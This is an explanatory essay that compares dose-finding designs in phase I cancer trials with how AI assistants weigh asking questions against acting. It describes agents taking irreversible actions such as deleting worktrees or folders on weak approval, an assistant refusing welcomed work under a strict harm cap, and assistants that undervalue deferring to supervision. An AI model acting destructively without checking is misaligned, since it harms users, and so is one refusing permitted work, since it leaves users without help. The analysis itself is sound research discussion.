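| Design | Total risk | Patients overdosed | Patients with a dose-limiting toxicity | Typical error of the final estimate (share of dose range) |
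|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning by rollout | 0.81 | 29% | 28% | 12.6% |
| Mixed design (first formula) | 0.92 | 23% | 25% | 12.8% |
| Escalation with overdose control | 1.13 | 20% | 26% | 13.8% |
| Continual reassessment method | 1.65 | 63% | 36% | 11.8% |
| 3+3 with ten levels | 1.87 | under 1% | 17% | 13.8% |

Planning overdosed more patients than overdose control did, yet its total risk was more than a quarter lower. An overdose here is any dose above the true tolerated dose, however slightly. The loss depends on how far a dose is from the tolerated dose, so several slight overdoses can add less loss than one large one or a run of doses that are far too low. Bartroff and Lai infer from the totals that the overdoses were smaller under planning. The toxicity rates, 28 and 26 per cent, are too close for the simulation to distinguish. The 3+3 rule almost never overdosed anyone, but it had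 the highest total risk in the table because it left many patients on doses too low to help.

The ranking depends partly on the choice of loss. Bartroff and Lai scored every design on the loss that overdose control minimises for each patient, which puts the continual reassessment method at a disadvantage. When the designs are scored on the continual reassessment method's own loss, that method does better than overdose control, and a rollout built on it does better than both. The planning design also had the right family of curves and the right prior, so the simulation mainly measures how large its advantage is under good conditions. In *Bayesian Models and Decision Algorithms for Complex Early Phase Clinical Trials*, Thall (2010) warns that calling a design "optimal" without saying what it is optimal for can be very misleading, because the goals of a trial often conflict.

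Planning still did better than overdose control when the prior was wrong. When the true tolerated dose was near the bottom of the expected range, planning's total risk doubled to 1.64 and it overdosed 39 per cent of patients, while overdose control had a total risk of 2.29 and overdosed 46 per cent. Using a cautious step-by-step scheme to choose most of the first six patients' doses reduced planning's total risk to 1.39 and its overdose rate to 33 per cent.

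Patients outside the trial affect these totals only through the square of the final error. For the planning design, that is 0.126 squared, or about 0.016, which is 2 per cent of its total risk. Nearly all of the benefit of planning in this simulation therefore goes to later patients in the same trial.

*Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Bartroff and Lai, 2011) describes a simpler design that makes the weight on later patients explicit. Each dose is chosen to minimise the present patient's loss plus λ (lambda) times the expected loss of a single later patient, who represents all the rest, and λ can be more than 1. In 10,000 simulated trials, raising λ from 1 to 4 made the final estimate more accurate and also reduced overdoses within the trial, from an average of 30 per cent of patients to 27 per cent.

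However, in about one decision in seven, the design raised the dose right after a toxicity or lowered it right after a patient had none. A higher dose after a toxicity may be informative, but a doctor would struggle to justify it to the patient who receives it.

### Choosing doses at random

Computer scientists study the same dilemma as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. One of the oldest solutions, Thompson sampling, was proposed in 1933 for comparing medical treatments. It chooses treatments at random, giving each a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best. Technology companies began using the method in the 2000s to allocate web traffic. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that the case for such methods must be at least as strong for patients' outcomes as for advertising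 revenue. But a phase I trial has a few dozen patients whom a bad dose could seriously injure, whereas a website can show a poor layout to a thousand visitors without hurting any of them.

In the worked example, the continual reassessment method stayed at level 3 after one of three patients at that level had a toxicity. Thompson sampling would give the next group level 5 about one time in eight, even though the estimated risk of toxicity there was 56 per cent. It would do so because the least toxic curve, under which level 5 is the best dose, still had a probability of 12 per cent.

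Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, therefore restrict the random choice to admissible doses. A dose is admissible if patients have already received it or it is the next one up, and if it is not too likely to be more toxic than the dose closest to the target. They simulated trials of 36 patients in nine scenarios, with six dose levels and a target toxicity rate of 30 per cent. The restricted version found the right dose more often than the continual reassessment method in five scenarios, mostly by small margins, but less often by 7 to 10 percentage points in three others. On average, it found the right dose in about 54 per cent of trials, compared with 56 per cent for the continual reassessment method.

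The restricted version's advantage was in safety. In one scenario both designs found the right dose 42 per cent of the time, but the restricted version gave 16 per cent of patients a dose above it, compared with 32 per cent. It also gave 56 per cent of patients a dose below the right one, compared with 38 per cent, so it partly replaced harm from overdosing with harm from underdosing. Random choice may not explain the lower rate of overdosing, because the continual reassessment method ran without the admissibility rules, which a trial team could add to it.

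*Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) instead uses two samplers, one for benefit and one for safety, because ordinary Thompson sampling does not use safety results.

Kojima (2022), in *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, found that plain Thompson sampling varies too much in small trials. Kojima added it to two standard designs that raise or lower the dose according to the toxicity results at the current dose. In six scenarios with 36 patients, the modified designs never found the right dose more often than the originals. When the highest dose was the right one, one of the designs found it 49 per cent of the time on its own and 17 per cent of the time with Thompson sampling. A version that used averages instead of random draws, which removes the deliberate experimentation, did better than that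 same design alone in four of the six scenarios.

Some bandit methods aim only to identify the best option, so bad outcomes along the way don't count against them. A typical one tries every dose on the same number of patients, drops the worse half of the doses and repeats with the rest. With 36 patients and six levels, it would start by giving each dose, including the highest, to two people. Aziz and colleagues call this highly unethical unless the team already knows it has excluded the doses that are too toxic.

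A trial can learn without trying extreme doses. Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2019), in *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?*, note that under natural assumptions a very large trial can identify the tolerated dose even if it eventually uses only two doses. Aziz and colleagues similarly describe the most efficient allocation as one that uses only doses next to the tolerated one. The most informative doses in a trial are therefore often close to the best one for the patient. An assistant may not have this advantage, because unless it asks, it may learn how a user feels about deletion only by deleting something.

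### When few patients remain

Thompson sampling explores as much with two patients left as with two hundred if the uncertainty is the same, whereas planning accounts for how many patients remain. In September 2026 Lee applied planning to trials that measure toxicity as a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no event. The loss combines the number of toxicities, the number of patients given more than the tolerated dose and the error of the final estimate, using weights the team fixes in advance. It includes no separate bonus for learning, so a result has value only if it can change a later dose.

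In Lee's design, the last dose given is also the final estimate, so the last group's results have no value for dosing. Bartroff and Lai's formula leaves a small reason to experiment even on the last patient, because that result can still improve the estimate.

Waiting has a drawback too, since it can put the true tolerated dose out of reach. Lee's design never lowers the dose, and raises it by at most 3.5 units per group of three patients. After 33 of 45 patients, at a dose of 36, it can still reach 50. If it holds the dose for one group, it can reach only 46.5. The final error will then be at least 7 per cent if the true tolerated dose is 50.

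Lee proves that exact planning never has a higher expected loss than the overdose-controlled rule it starts from. The proof does not automatically extend to planning with a limited number of simulations, but in Lee's tests planning lowered the average loss under all three sets of weights. Planning with weights that favoured precision reduced the final error under all three limits on dose increases, and planning with weights that favoured safety reduced toxicities and overdoses under two of them. Lee tested only a straight-line curve with one unknown slope, because more flexible models need refitting after every simulated group.

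### Who bears the cost

Thall asks statisticians to consider how an algorithm's use of earlier results affects "patient number 7". O'Quigley and Conaway hold that every patient in a phase I trial must receive the dose level the team believes is best. These patients are so ill that a more accurate estimate will probably come too late to help them. A doctor who gives one of them a dose that looks worse in order to learn from it is using that patient for the benefit of others.

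On the other side, patient 20 is as ill as patient 3 and has only arrived later. Caution also harms people. Bartroff and Lai cite a review of phase I trials in which many patients received doses that later proved too low to work. Patients who had to choose a design before knowing their place in the queue would have good reason to choose planning, because in the 24-patient simulation the average loss per patient was about 0.033 under planning and 0.046 under overdose control.

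This is a good argument for some experimentation within a trial, since all patients face the same gamble before they know their places in the queue. It is weaker once they know, because the early patients bear most of the experimentation and the later ones get most of the benefit.

The dilemma is mildest for an assistant when the same user keeps returning. If the user objects when it archives some of Monday's mail, it can use that objection to sort the same user's mail better for the rest of the year. When the benefit goes to other users, there are two reasons to give it less weight than a trial gives to later patients. Users differ in what they want, so a mistake with one user may teach the assistant little about the next. Also, phase I patients have agreed to take part in research, while people who ask for a tidy mailbox usually haven't.

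An assistant that puts the present user first can still take bold actions. If the chance that users like archiving were 70 per cent, even a myopic assistant would archive. It would refuse only actions that look worse for this user but benefit someone else.

### When millions will follow

In the mailbox example, the experiment's expected harm outweighs its benefit if only two more mailboxes will follow, but if a million will, the expected gain is 1.2 million points. By the same arithmetic, the experiment would still be justified if the first user lost a hundred thousand points, perhaps through the loss of years of correspondence. A total-risk formula allows this because it adds up losses without limiting what any one person loses.

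The same thing happens in a drug trial if the final estimate counts for more. A successful drug may go on to treat many thousands of people, and a slight gain in accuracy for them can easily outweigh a great deal of harm to 24 trial patients. Bartroff and Lai count the final error only once. If they counted it more than about 430 times, the continual reassessment method would score better than planning on their figures, even though it overdosed 63 per cent of patients, because its typical error was 11.8 per cent of the dose range and planning's was 12.6 per cent. The figure of 430 is only an illustration, because that difference in accuracy is well within the simulation's margin of error and a planner with the new weight would choose different doses.

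The argument about the queue has an uncomfortable implication. Someone who might be any of 24 trial patients or a million later ones is almost certainly one of the million, so they would have reason to accept almost any treatment of the 24.

Discounting limits the total weight given to future patients, but someone still has to choose the discount rate. For a trial with no fixed end, Bartroff and Lai describe a version in which each patient counts slightly less than the one before. If each counts 90 per cent as much, all the later patients together count nine times as much as the present one. At 99.9 per cent, they count 999 times as much. This version suits a deployed assistant, which has no last user.

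A more promising answer is to limit the risk to each person first, and use the value of learning only to choose among the actions that remain. The admissible doses of Aziz and colleagues work roughly this way. But a strict limit can make doses too low. One design in Bartroff and Lai's comparison chose the most informative dose under a tight limit on the probability of overdose. It overdosed only 4 per cent of patients, but so many doses were too low that its total risk was 1.96, higher than that of the 3+3 rule with ten levels.

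Unlike a small trial, a company with millions of users can spread an experiment across many people so that each bears little risk. Instead of risking one person's whole mailbox, it could archive one message for each of ten thousand people, who can easily restore it. A large number of later users is then a reason to run more tests with less risk to each person. This works only for questions that small actions can answer. For example, archiving ten thousand messages would give poor evidence of how people would feel about a deleted mailbox.

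## Asking instead of acting

A trial team can't find out how much of a drug a patient will tolerate by asking beforehand. The patient can describe symptoms only after taking the dose, so someone has to take the risk first. An assistant can often ask the user what it needs to know before it acts. Gaubert's coding agent, for example, could have listed the worktrees and asked which ones to keep.

Questions take the user's time, though, and an assistant that checks every step is not much help. An assistant needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking.

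### What a question is worth

The net value of a question is the expected result of acting after the answer, minus the expected result of acting now, minus whatever is lost by asking.

Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. Acting on the right reading scores 1 point, acting on the wrong one loses 10, and asking the user a question subtracts 0.2. Acting on the likelier reading has an expected score of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3 points. If the user's answer shows which reading is right, asking first scores 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. Asking is therefore 3.1 points better than acting on the likelier reading, and 0.8 points better than doing nothing, which scores 0.

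Now suppose the user can correct a mistake at a loss of 0.5. A wrong guess is then worth 0.5 instead of −10, and acting at once is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. This is slightly more than asking is worth, so the assistant should act and let the user correct it if necessary.

How sure the assistant should be before it acts without asking depends heavily on what a mistake would do:

| Result of a wrong guess | Acting beats asking if the likelier reading has a probability above |
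|---|---|
| A loss of 10 | 98% |
| A loss of 1 | 90% |
| A correction that costs 0.5 | 60% |

A common shortcut is to ask whenever the assistant's confidence falls below some fixed level. No single level suits all three rows.

The calculations also assume that the answer is informative. Gaubert's "Yeah go ahead" was uninformative, so the agent learned almost nothing by offering to clean up.

### REVOIR step by step

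In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned this calculation into a working method called REVOIR, which runs on an ordinary language model without extra training.

1. The model proposes several intents that could lie behind the request (five in one set of tests) and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores become weights that add up to 1.
2. The model drafts an answer or action and rates it against each intent. The weighted average is the expected reward for acting now.
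3. The model writes some candidate questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each intent, updates the weights and rates what it would then do.
4. If the user will be able to object, the model also simulates corrections and adds the value of a second attempt to the value of acting.
5. After subtracting the costs, the assistant asks only if asking is worth more than acting.

The method calculates the value of each question as if the assistant will act as soon as the user replies. It therefore assigns no value to either of two questions that are useful only together.

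One test used simulated cooking tasks, such as making an omelette for a user with hidden preferences about things like non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked by about 6 percentage points. These results relied on examples of other users' preferences. Without them, REVOIR satisfied about 50 per cent, roughly the same as always asking, but with an eleventh of the questions. The test put almost no penalty on questions, so REVOIR must have asked few because it estimated that further answers would make little difference to the plan.

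REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while its rivals could mix questions and actions. This restriction may have helped REVOIR, though Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat it as a handicap. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tested two models on building software from incomplete client requirements. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the agent finished its questions before coding, and seven only when it could keep asking while coding. With the other, the figures were 29 and three.

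A second test used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. With a small model, REVOIR's best score for correctness was 0.55, compared with 0.49 for answering straight away and 0.62 for a model that had seen the right answer. REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer. At the most generous setting for message length, it asked 2.6 questions per conversation instead of 5.6, users made 1.3 corrections, and correctness did not fall. For the other methods, the total number of questions and corrections rose.

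Ordinary reasoning models did not weigh questions in this way. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort rose above the "low" setting, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other models, and suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they had understood the question.

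An assistant has options between asking and guessing. In the same tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did best by answering every interpretation of the question at once, such as by listing the Santas from four versions of the film. The scoring did not penalise length, however, and this approach works only for information, since an agent cannot both delete a folder and keep it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, has a separate category for agents that state an assumption and carry on. This lets the user correct a misinterpretation, provided they read the assumption and the work is easy to redo.

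### Knowing more without deciding better

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) contains nearly the same formula. Its agent asks only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, each with a fixed penalty. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, flight booking and online shopping. The agent also responded to the stakes, as it should. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking about a medical diagnosis worth 10 points for several rounds after a confidence rule would have stopped. By contrast, the agents that Ji and colleagues tested on server maintenance hardly reacted to the stakes.

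The agent did less well when the penalty for asking was high. At the highest penalty in one test it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. The agent asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the penalty, so the negative score suggests that it overestimated how much the answers would help.

In June 2026, Deng, Li and colleagues trained a small model to write questions on behalf of a larger agent (*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*). They rewarded the small model according to how much each exchange raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. On simulated customer-service tasks, the average success rate of five agents rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0 per cent. When Deng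 and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions for one agent, success improved at first and then levelled off or fell.

Giving one of the agents the user's full intent from the start raised its success rate only from 15.4 to 18 per cent, so vague requests were not the main obstacle in these tasks. Training with this method also requires the user's true goal, which real users may not be able to state. The question-writer runs only after the agent has used a tool and received the result, which is too late if the tool has deleted something.

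A more basic problem with rewarding information is that an answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without affecting the decision. Suppose an assistant is about to delete a folder. The user is equally likely to have made it for an experiment or for a code review, and the purpose has no bearing on whether to delete it. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the folder holds work the user needs. Asking about the purpose yields one bit of information, while asking about needed work yields only 0.47 bits, so an assistant that maximises information would ask about the purpose first. But if a correct deletion earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 10, asking about needed work is worth 0.9 points before subtracting the penalty for asking, while asking about the purpose is worth nothing.

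*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes the same waste in robots that learn from people's choices. Many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so asking questions to distinguish between them does not help. The paper's method instead chooses questions whose answers help determine how the robot should behave or rank its options. It did up to 85 per cent better than the information-gain method at learning rewards that carried over to new settings. A dose-finding trial avoids this waste in the same way, by learning the toxicity curve near the target and estimating the rest only roughly.

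Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version of REVOIR that optimizes for information instead of reward. At its most generous setting, it asked nine questions per conversation and scored 0.54, while REVOIR scored 0.55 with 5.6 questions. When users could make corrections, the information version's best score was slightly higher, 0.58 against 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR. Reasoning about decisions therefore mainly reduces the number of questions and does not make the answers much better.

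Coding agents also need to ask questions that matter. *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does. It reports that models left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions, while an earlier method based on disagreement between sample programs asks many unnecessary ones. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *CLEAT* (2026) found that methods with similar asking rates could differ substantially in how well they judged when to ask. Its own method asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions.

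### How often deployed agents ask

The two large sets of field data from 2026 conflict. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on half a million sessions and found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Inexperienced users interrupted in about 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Only 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

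In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked them questions, the reverse of Anthropic's finding. Claude Code asked in about 3 per cent of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent. Users also pushed back after about 46 per cent of their prompts, once the agent had finished. Baumann and colleagues call the difference from Anthropic's figures surprising. Their developers are early adopters, which may explain part of it. Pushback also includes reports that the code failed, so the 46 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the agent misread its instructions.

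Neither source shows whether the agent asked questions at the right moments, and Anthropic says the agent may not have. In the open-source sessions, at least, users corrected the agent far more often than they answered its questions. Whether this is good depends on how well corrections work.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Acting first and accepting corrections has advantages. An assistant can ask only about interpretations of a request that it has thought of, but a user who sees the result may object to something the assistant had not considered. Most actions can also be undone. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool uses by agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, though a model made that estimate.

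However, the user has to notice the mistake. In the worked example, acting at once was worth 0.85 points because every wrong guess led to a correction. Suppose the user catches only some mistakes, and the rest still lose 10 points each. Acting then beats asking only if the user catches more than 98 per cent of them. If the user catches 90 per cent, acting is worth 0.54 points, compared with 0.8 for asking.

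Users seem to miss far more than this. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) defines an invisible failure as one that the user does not catch or react to, and may even thank the AI for. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6 per cent of failures were invisible among the least skilled users, and 22.1 per cent among highly skilled ones. If those rates applied to the worked example, acting first would be worth −1.85 points with an unskilled user and 0.15 with a skilled one. The comparison is rough, because people may notice a missing folder sooner than a wrong answer in a chat. Even so, unskilled users probably need an assistant to ask more than skilled users do, because they are less able to correct it.

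REVOIR's estimate of corrections is too optimistic here because its formula in effect treats users as catching every mistake. In the question-answering tests, it set the chance of a correction at 1 minus the probability of the most likely intent. If two possible intents have probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, the formula gives a 30 per cent chance of a correction, which is also the chance that the more likely intent is wrong.

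Noticing a mistake may not be enough either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) catalogues such failures, including agents that return control only after a consequential action has begun and mistakes that users cannot undo. Corrections can also fail to last. In interviews for *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), one of 12 heavy users described retyping the same constraints because the answers kept drifting. If each mistake in the worked example takes two corrections, acting immediately is worth 0.7 points, so asking is again better.

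In dose-finding trials, doctors watch each patient for side effects through the first cycle of treatment, whether or not the patient complains. An assistant could come back after a large change, show what it did and ask whether anything is missing. This takes about as much effort from the user as being asked beforehand, so it makes most sense where the user can judge a result more easily than a plan.

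### Users who are tired or undecided

Dong and colleagues subtract the same penalty for the tenth question as for the first, and acknowledge that real mental effort is more complicated. A tired user may also answer carelessly, which matters more than the lost time. Suppose the user in the worked example picks the wrong reading one time in ten. The assistant can then safely act only when the answer confirms the reading that was already more likely, and the value of asking falls from 0.8 points to 0.13. Unnecessary questions may therefore make the necessary ones less useful. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act unprompted, suggests letting users limit or postpone questions. It also warns against endlessly trying to remove variation that is simply part of how people behave.

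Some users have no answer to give, since a user may form a preference only when the assistant offers a choice. A patient's tolerance for a drug, by contrast, exists before anyone measures it. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains assistants to bring up possibilities that a user might turn out to want, but notes that a user with no initial direction gives the assistant more influence over what they come to want. Its own model avoids this difficulty by assuming that users already lean towards certain options and never abandon an intent once they have found it. In SWE-chat, however, real users redirected the goal partway through 4.6 per cent of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0 per cent of the others.

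Most of these methods have been tried only with simulated users, usually a language model that knows the right intent and answers when asked. Such a user can be too helpful. If it reveals the goal in reply to any generic question during training, the assistant learns to ask generic questions, so Deng and colleagues had to write a stricter one.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user's judgments with people's. The two agreed on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, but the simulated user accepted seven of the 15 answers that people rejected. Though the sample is small, it suggests that the simulated user was weakest at noticing bad answers, which corrections depend on. REVOIR also performed well when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of its questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess". The test did not cover users who answer confidently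 but wrongly.

### Deferring to the user

An assistant can also propose one action and let the user approve or stop it. Benavoli and colleagues analyse this choice in a model where the assistant can act, defer or do nothing, and where the interaction ends if the user refuses. In the worked example, deferring is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 points if the user approves only the right plan. Deferring scores lower than asking which reading is right, because a refusal leaves the job undone, but much higher than acting without checking.

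Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant will always accept supervision from a fully rational user. If the user sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant will accept supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the user wants. For example, an assistant that treats its 70 per cent reading as certain will value acting at 1 point and deferring at 0.8, so it never defers.

The user's mistakes also matter, because deferring is worse than doing nothing if the user approves more than one in six wrong plans. Quick approvals like Gaubert's, given after weeks of reliable work, make deferring unsafe.

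Some of a user's apparent mistakes come from how the assistant asks. Benavoli and colleagues show that a person forced to choose between two options they cannot rank may choose differently on different days. This inconsistency looks irrational to an assistant, which gives it a reason to defer less. The assistant should therefore let the user say that neither option is better, though it still has to decide what to do after hearing that answer.

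### One model makes every estimate

All of these calculations depend on their inputs. In REVOIR's question-answering tests, a single language model proposes the readings, weighs them, predicts the user's replies and rates its own answers, so one misreading of the request can affect every step. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 99 per cent to a reading that should get 70. It will value acting at 0.89 points, more than the 0.8 for asking, and take an action that is really worth −2.3. If the right reading is not on its list, it will assign no value to a question that would reveal that reading.

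Dong and colleagues found that models' probabilities were reasonably accurate in an animal-guessing game but less accurate in medical diagnosis, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much. Pursuing the goals users would most want includes knowing when to stop and ask, and Anthropic still considers getting agents to pursue those goals one of the harder unsolved problems in building them.

The estimate of harm is just as vulnerable to error. If an agent wrongly believes that a user can easily restore a deleted folder, it will enter a harm of 0.5 into the formula instead of 10, and the result will favour acting. Clinicians in dose-finding trials judge harm separately, by defining dose-limiting toxicities before the statistical model receives any results. A developer could likewise list in advance the actions, such as force-deleting a folder with uncommitted changes, that an agent must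 treat as irreversible whatever it believes about the particular case.

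## Limiting the probability of harm

A developer who has listed an agent's irreversible actions must still decide how much risk of a mistake to allow. Dose-finding trials can set such a limit as a probability. *Cancer phase I clinical trials* (Babb, Rogatko and Zacks, 1998) proposed a design called escalation with overdose control. The trial team first fixes the largest probability of overdose it will accept for the next patient, called the feasibility bound, which is often 25 per cent. The patient then receives the highest dose whose probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose is within that bound.

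### Three to one

For example, a trial might have five evenly spaced dose levels, with results so far giving probabilities of 5, 10, 20, 35 and 30 per cent that the tolerated dose is level 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The average is 3.75, so choosing the level closest to the average would give the next patient level 4. However, level 4 is an overdose if the tolerated dose is level 1, 2 or 3, and those probabilities add up to 35 per cent. The probability that level 3 is an overdose is 15 per cent, so under a bound of 25 per cent the next patient gets level 3.

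| Dose given | Probability that it is too high | Probability that it is too low | Average loss with equal penalties | Average loss if overdosing is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0% | 95% | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Level 2 | 5% | 85% | 1.85 | 1.95 |
| Level 3 | 15% | 65% | 1.15 | 1.55 |
| Level 4 | 35% | 30% | 0.85 | 1.95 |
| Level 5 | 70% | 0% | 1.25 | 3.75 |

Both losses add one point for each level below the tolerated dose. For each level above it, the loss in the fourth column adds one point and the loss in the last column adds three. Equal penalties lead to choosing level 4, as the average did, and the three-to-one penalty leads to choosing level 3, as the bound did.

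The bound and the penalty agree whatever the probabilities are. Let α (alpha) be the bound, and let F(x) be the probability that a dose x is an overdose. Each unit of underdose costs α and each unit of overdose costs 1 − α. Now raise the dose by a tiny amount d. If x was already too high, which has probability F(x), the loss grows by (1 − α)d. Otherwise it shrinks by αd. The average change is

(1 − α) × F(x) × d − α × (1 − F(x)) × d = (F(x) − α) × d

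This is negative as long as F(x) is below α, so raising the dose reduces the average loss until the probability of overdose reaches the bound.

With α at 25 per cent, the penalties are 0.75 per unit of overdose and 0.25 per unit of underdose, a ratio of three to one. A bound of 10 per cent implies nine to one, and a bound of 50 per cent implies equal penalties. The continual reassessment method tends to choose doses near the 50 per cent point, according to Zhang, Chiang and Wang (2021), in *Improving the Performance of Bayesian Logistic Regression Model with Overdose Control*. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, suggest choosing the bound from the ratio, so a team that considers an overdose k times as bad as an equally large underdose would set it at 1/(1 + k).

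The derivation assumes that harm grows in proportion to the size of the overdose. If a slight overdose causes nausea and a double overdose kills, no single ratio describes the harm, and the team would need a different loss function.

### Caps and exclusions

The Bayesian logistic regression model, a popular relative of this design, comes from Neuenschwander and colleagues' paper re-analysing the trial with two toxicities at 25 mg. It fits a curve with two adjustable numbers and prefers the dose most likely to have a toxicity rate within a target range, such as 16 to 33 per cent, but rules out any dose with more than a 25 per cent probability of a rate above that range. A dose slightly above the tolerated one does not count as excessive under this rule. *A Phase Ib, open-label, dose-finding study of alpelisib in combination with paclitaxel* set the threshold for an excessive dose at a true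 toxicity rate of 35 per cent, and *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437* reports a trial of another cancer drug with the same 25 per cent cap.

Interval designs compare the toxicity results at the current dose with a range around the target, then move up, stay or move down. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* (Saxena, Rubens and colleagues, 2022) describes the safety rule in one of them, the modified toxicity probability interval design. This design drops a dose once the probability that its toxicity rate exceeds the target passes a high threshold, and stops the trial if the lowest dose fails this test. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives the threshold as 95 per cent. Under this rule, a team needs evidence that a dose is too toxic before giving it up, whereas a 25 per cent cap requires evidence that a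 dose is safe before the team uses it.

The difference shows when three of six patients have a toxicity and the target is 30 per cent. If every toxicity rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate exceeds the target is now 87 per cent. That is below 95 per cent, so the dose remains available. Liao and colleagues point out that the interval design even gives the same dose to the next patients. It divides the probability of each range by the range's width, which puts the very wide "too toxic" range at a disadvantage. Their own version moves down a level whenever the probability of that range exceeds 75 per cent. Here it is 80 per cent, so the next patients would get a lower dose.

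### Patients who get too little

In the five-level example, the patient on level 3 has a 15 per cent chance of an overdose and a 65 per cent chance of receiving less than they could tolerate. The loss function behind the feasibility bound at least includes the second risk, which the cap in the Bayesian logistic design does not.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, twelve patients receive 10, 25, 50 or 100 mg of a drug, three at each dose, and none has a toxicity. Under the model, there is then a 78 per cent probability that 100 mg is too low. But the next three patients get 100 mg again, because the probability of excessive toxicity at 200 mg is 29 per cent, which is over the cap.

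The delay can use up much of a trial. Zhang and colleagues simulated trials of up to 45 patients with a cap of 30 per cent. In one scenario the right dose was 200 mg, and only about 5 per cent of patients would have a toxicity at 100 mg. On average, 14 patients received 100 mg and nine received 200 mg. The right dose was selected in 56 per cent of the trials, and no dose was selected in 35 per cent.

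Their remedy lets the risk of underdosing override the cap. In one version, the trial moves up a level if the current dose is more than three times as likely to be too low as too high. This raised the success rate from 56 to 75 per cent in the first scenario. In a scenario with a steeper curve, it raised the rate from 32 to 47 per cent, but the number of patients treated above the right dose rose from 0.8 to 2.7 per trial. The rule is based only on the current dose and leaves out the risk at the next one, which is the dose that could harm a patient. A version that accounts for the next dose's risk raised the success rate only to 62 per cent in the first scenario.

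Guo, Kent and colleagues (2024) propose the simpler change of raising the cap from 25 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent. In the 12-patient case, even a cap of 30 per cent would have allowed 200 mg.

Escalation with overdose control has a milder form of the same problem. *Improving Safety of the Continual Reassessment Method via a Modified Allocation Rule* (2018) notes that the design causes few toxicities but underestimates the tolerated dose in many realistic scenarios. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, compared a fixed 25 per cent bound with several bounds that rise during the trial. They simulated 1,000 trials of 40 patients in each of ten scenarios. With six dose levels, trials with the fixed bound overdosed the fewest patients, but in eight scenarios they also gave the fewest patients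 the right dose. They did best in the other two, where the right dose was the lowest one.

An assistant with a cap on the probability of harm and no penalty for doing too little could behave like the trial at 100 mg. It might refuse a slightly larger clean-up even after the user had welcomed a dozen small ones, although, unlike the trial team, it can ask the user whether to go ahead.

### Loosening the bound

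Many trials therefore start with a low bound and raise it to 50 per cent. The usual reason is that the team knows little at first, when a dose could turn out to be far too high, and learns more as the trial goes on. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial of the cancer drug R115777 that began with a bound of 30 per cent and raised it in small steps.

This reasoning has a weakness. Under the loss function, raising the bound from 25 to 50 per cent means that overdosing is three times as bad as underdosing for patient 3 but no worse for patient 30. Nothing about patient 30 justifies the change. The loss function already accounts for the size of an overdose, so it doesn't help that late overdoses may well be smaller. Uncertainty was also still large at the end of the R115777 trial. After 33 patients, the next dose would have been 328 mg per square metre of body surface, while the 95 per cent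 interval for the tolerated dose ran from 160 to 536. The better argument for loosening the bound is that the trial reaches the right dose sooner, which mostly benefits later patients.

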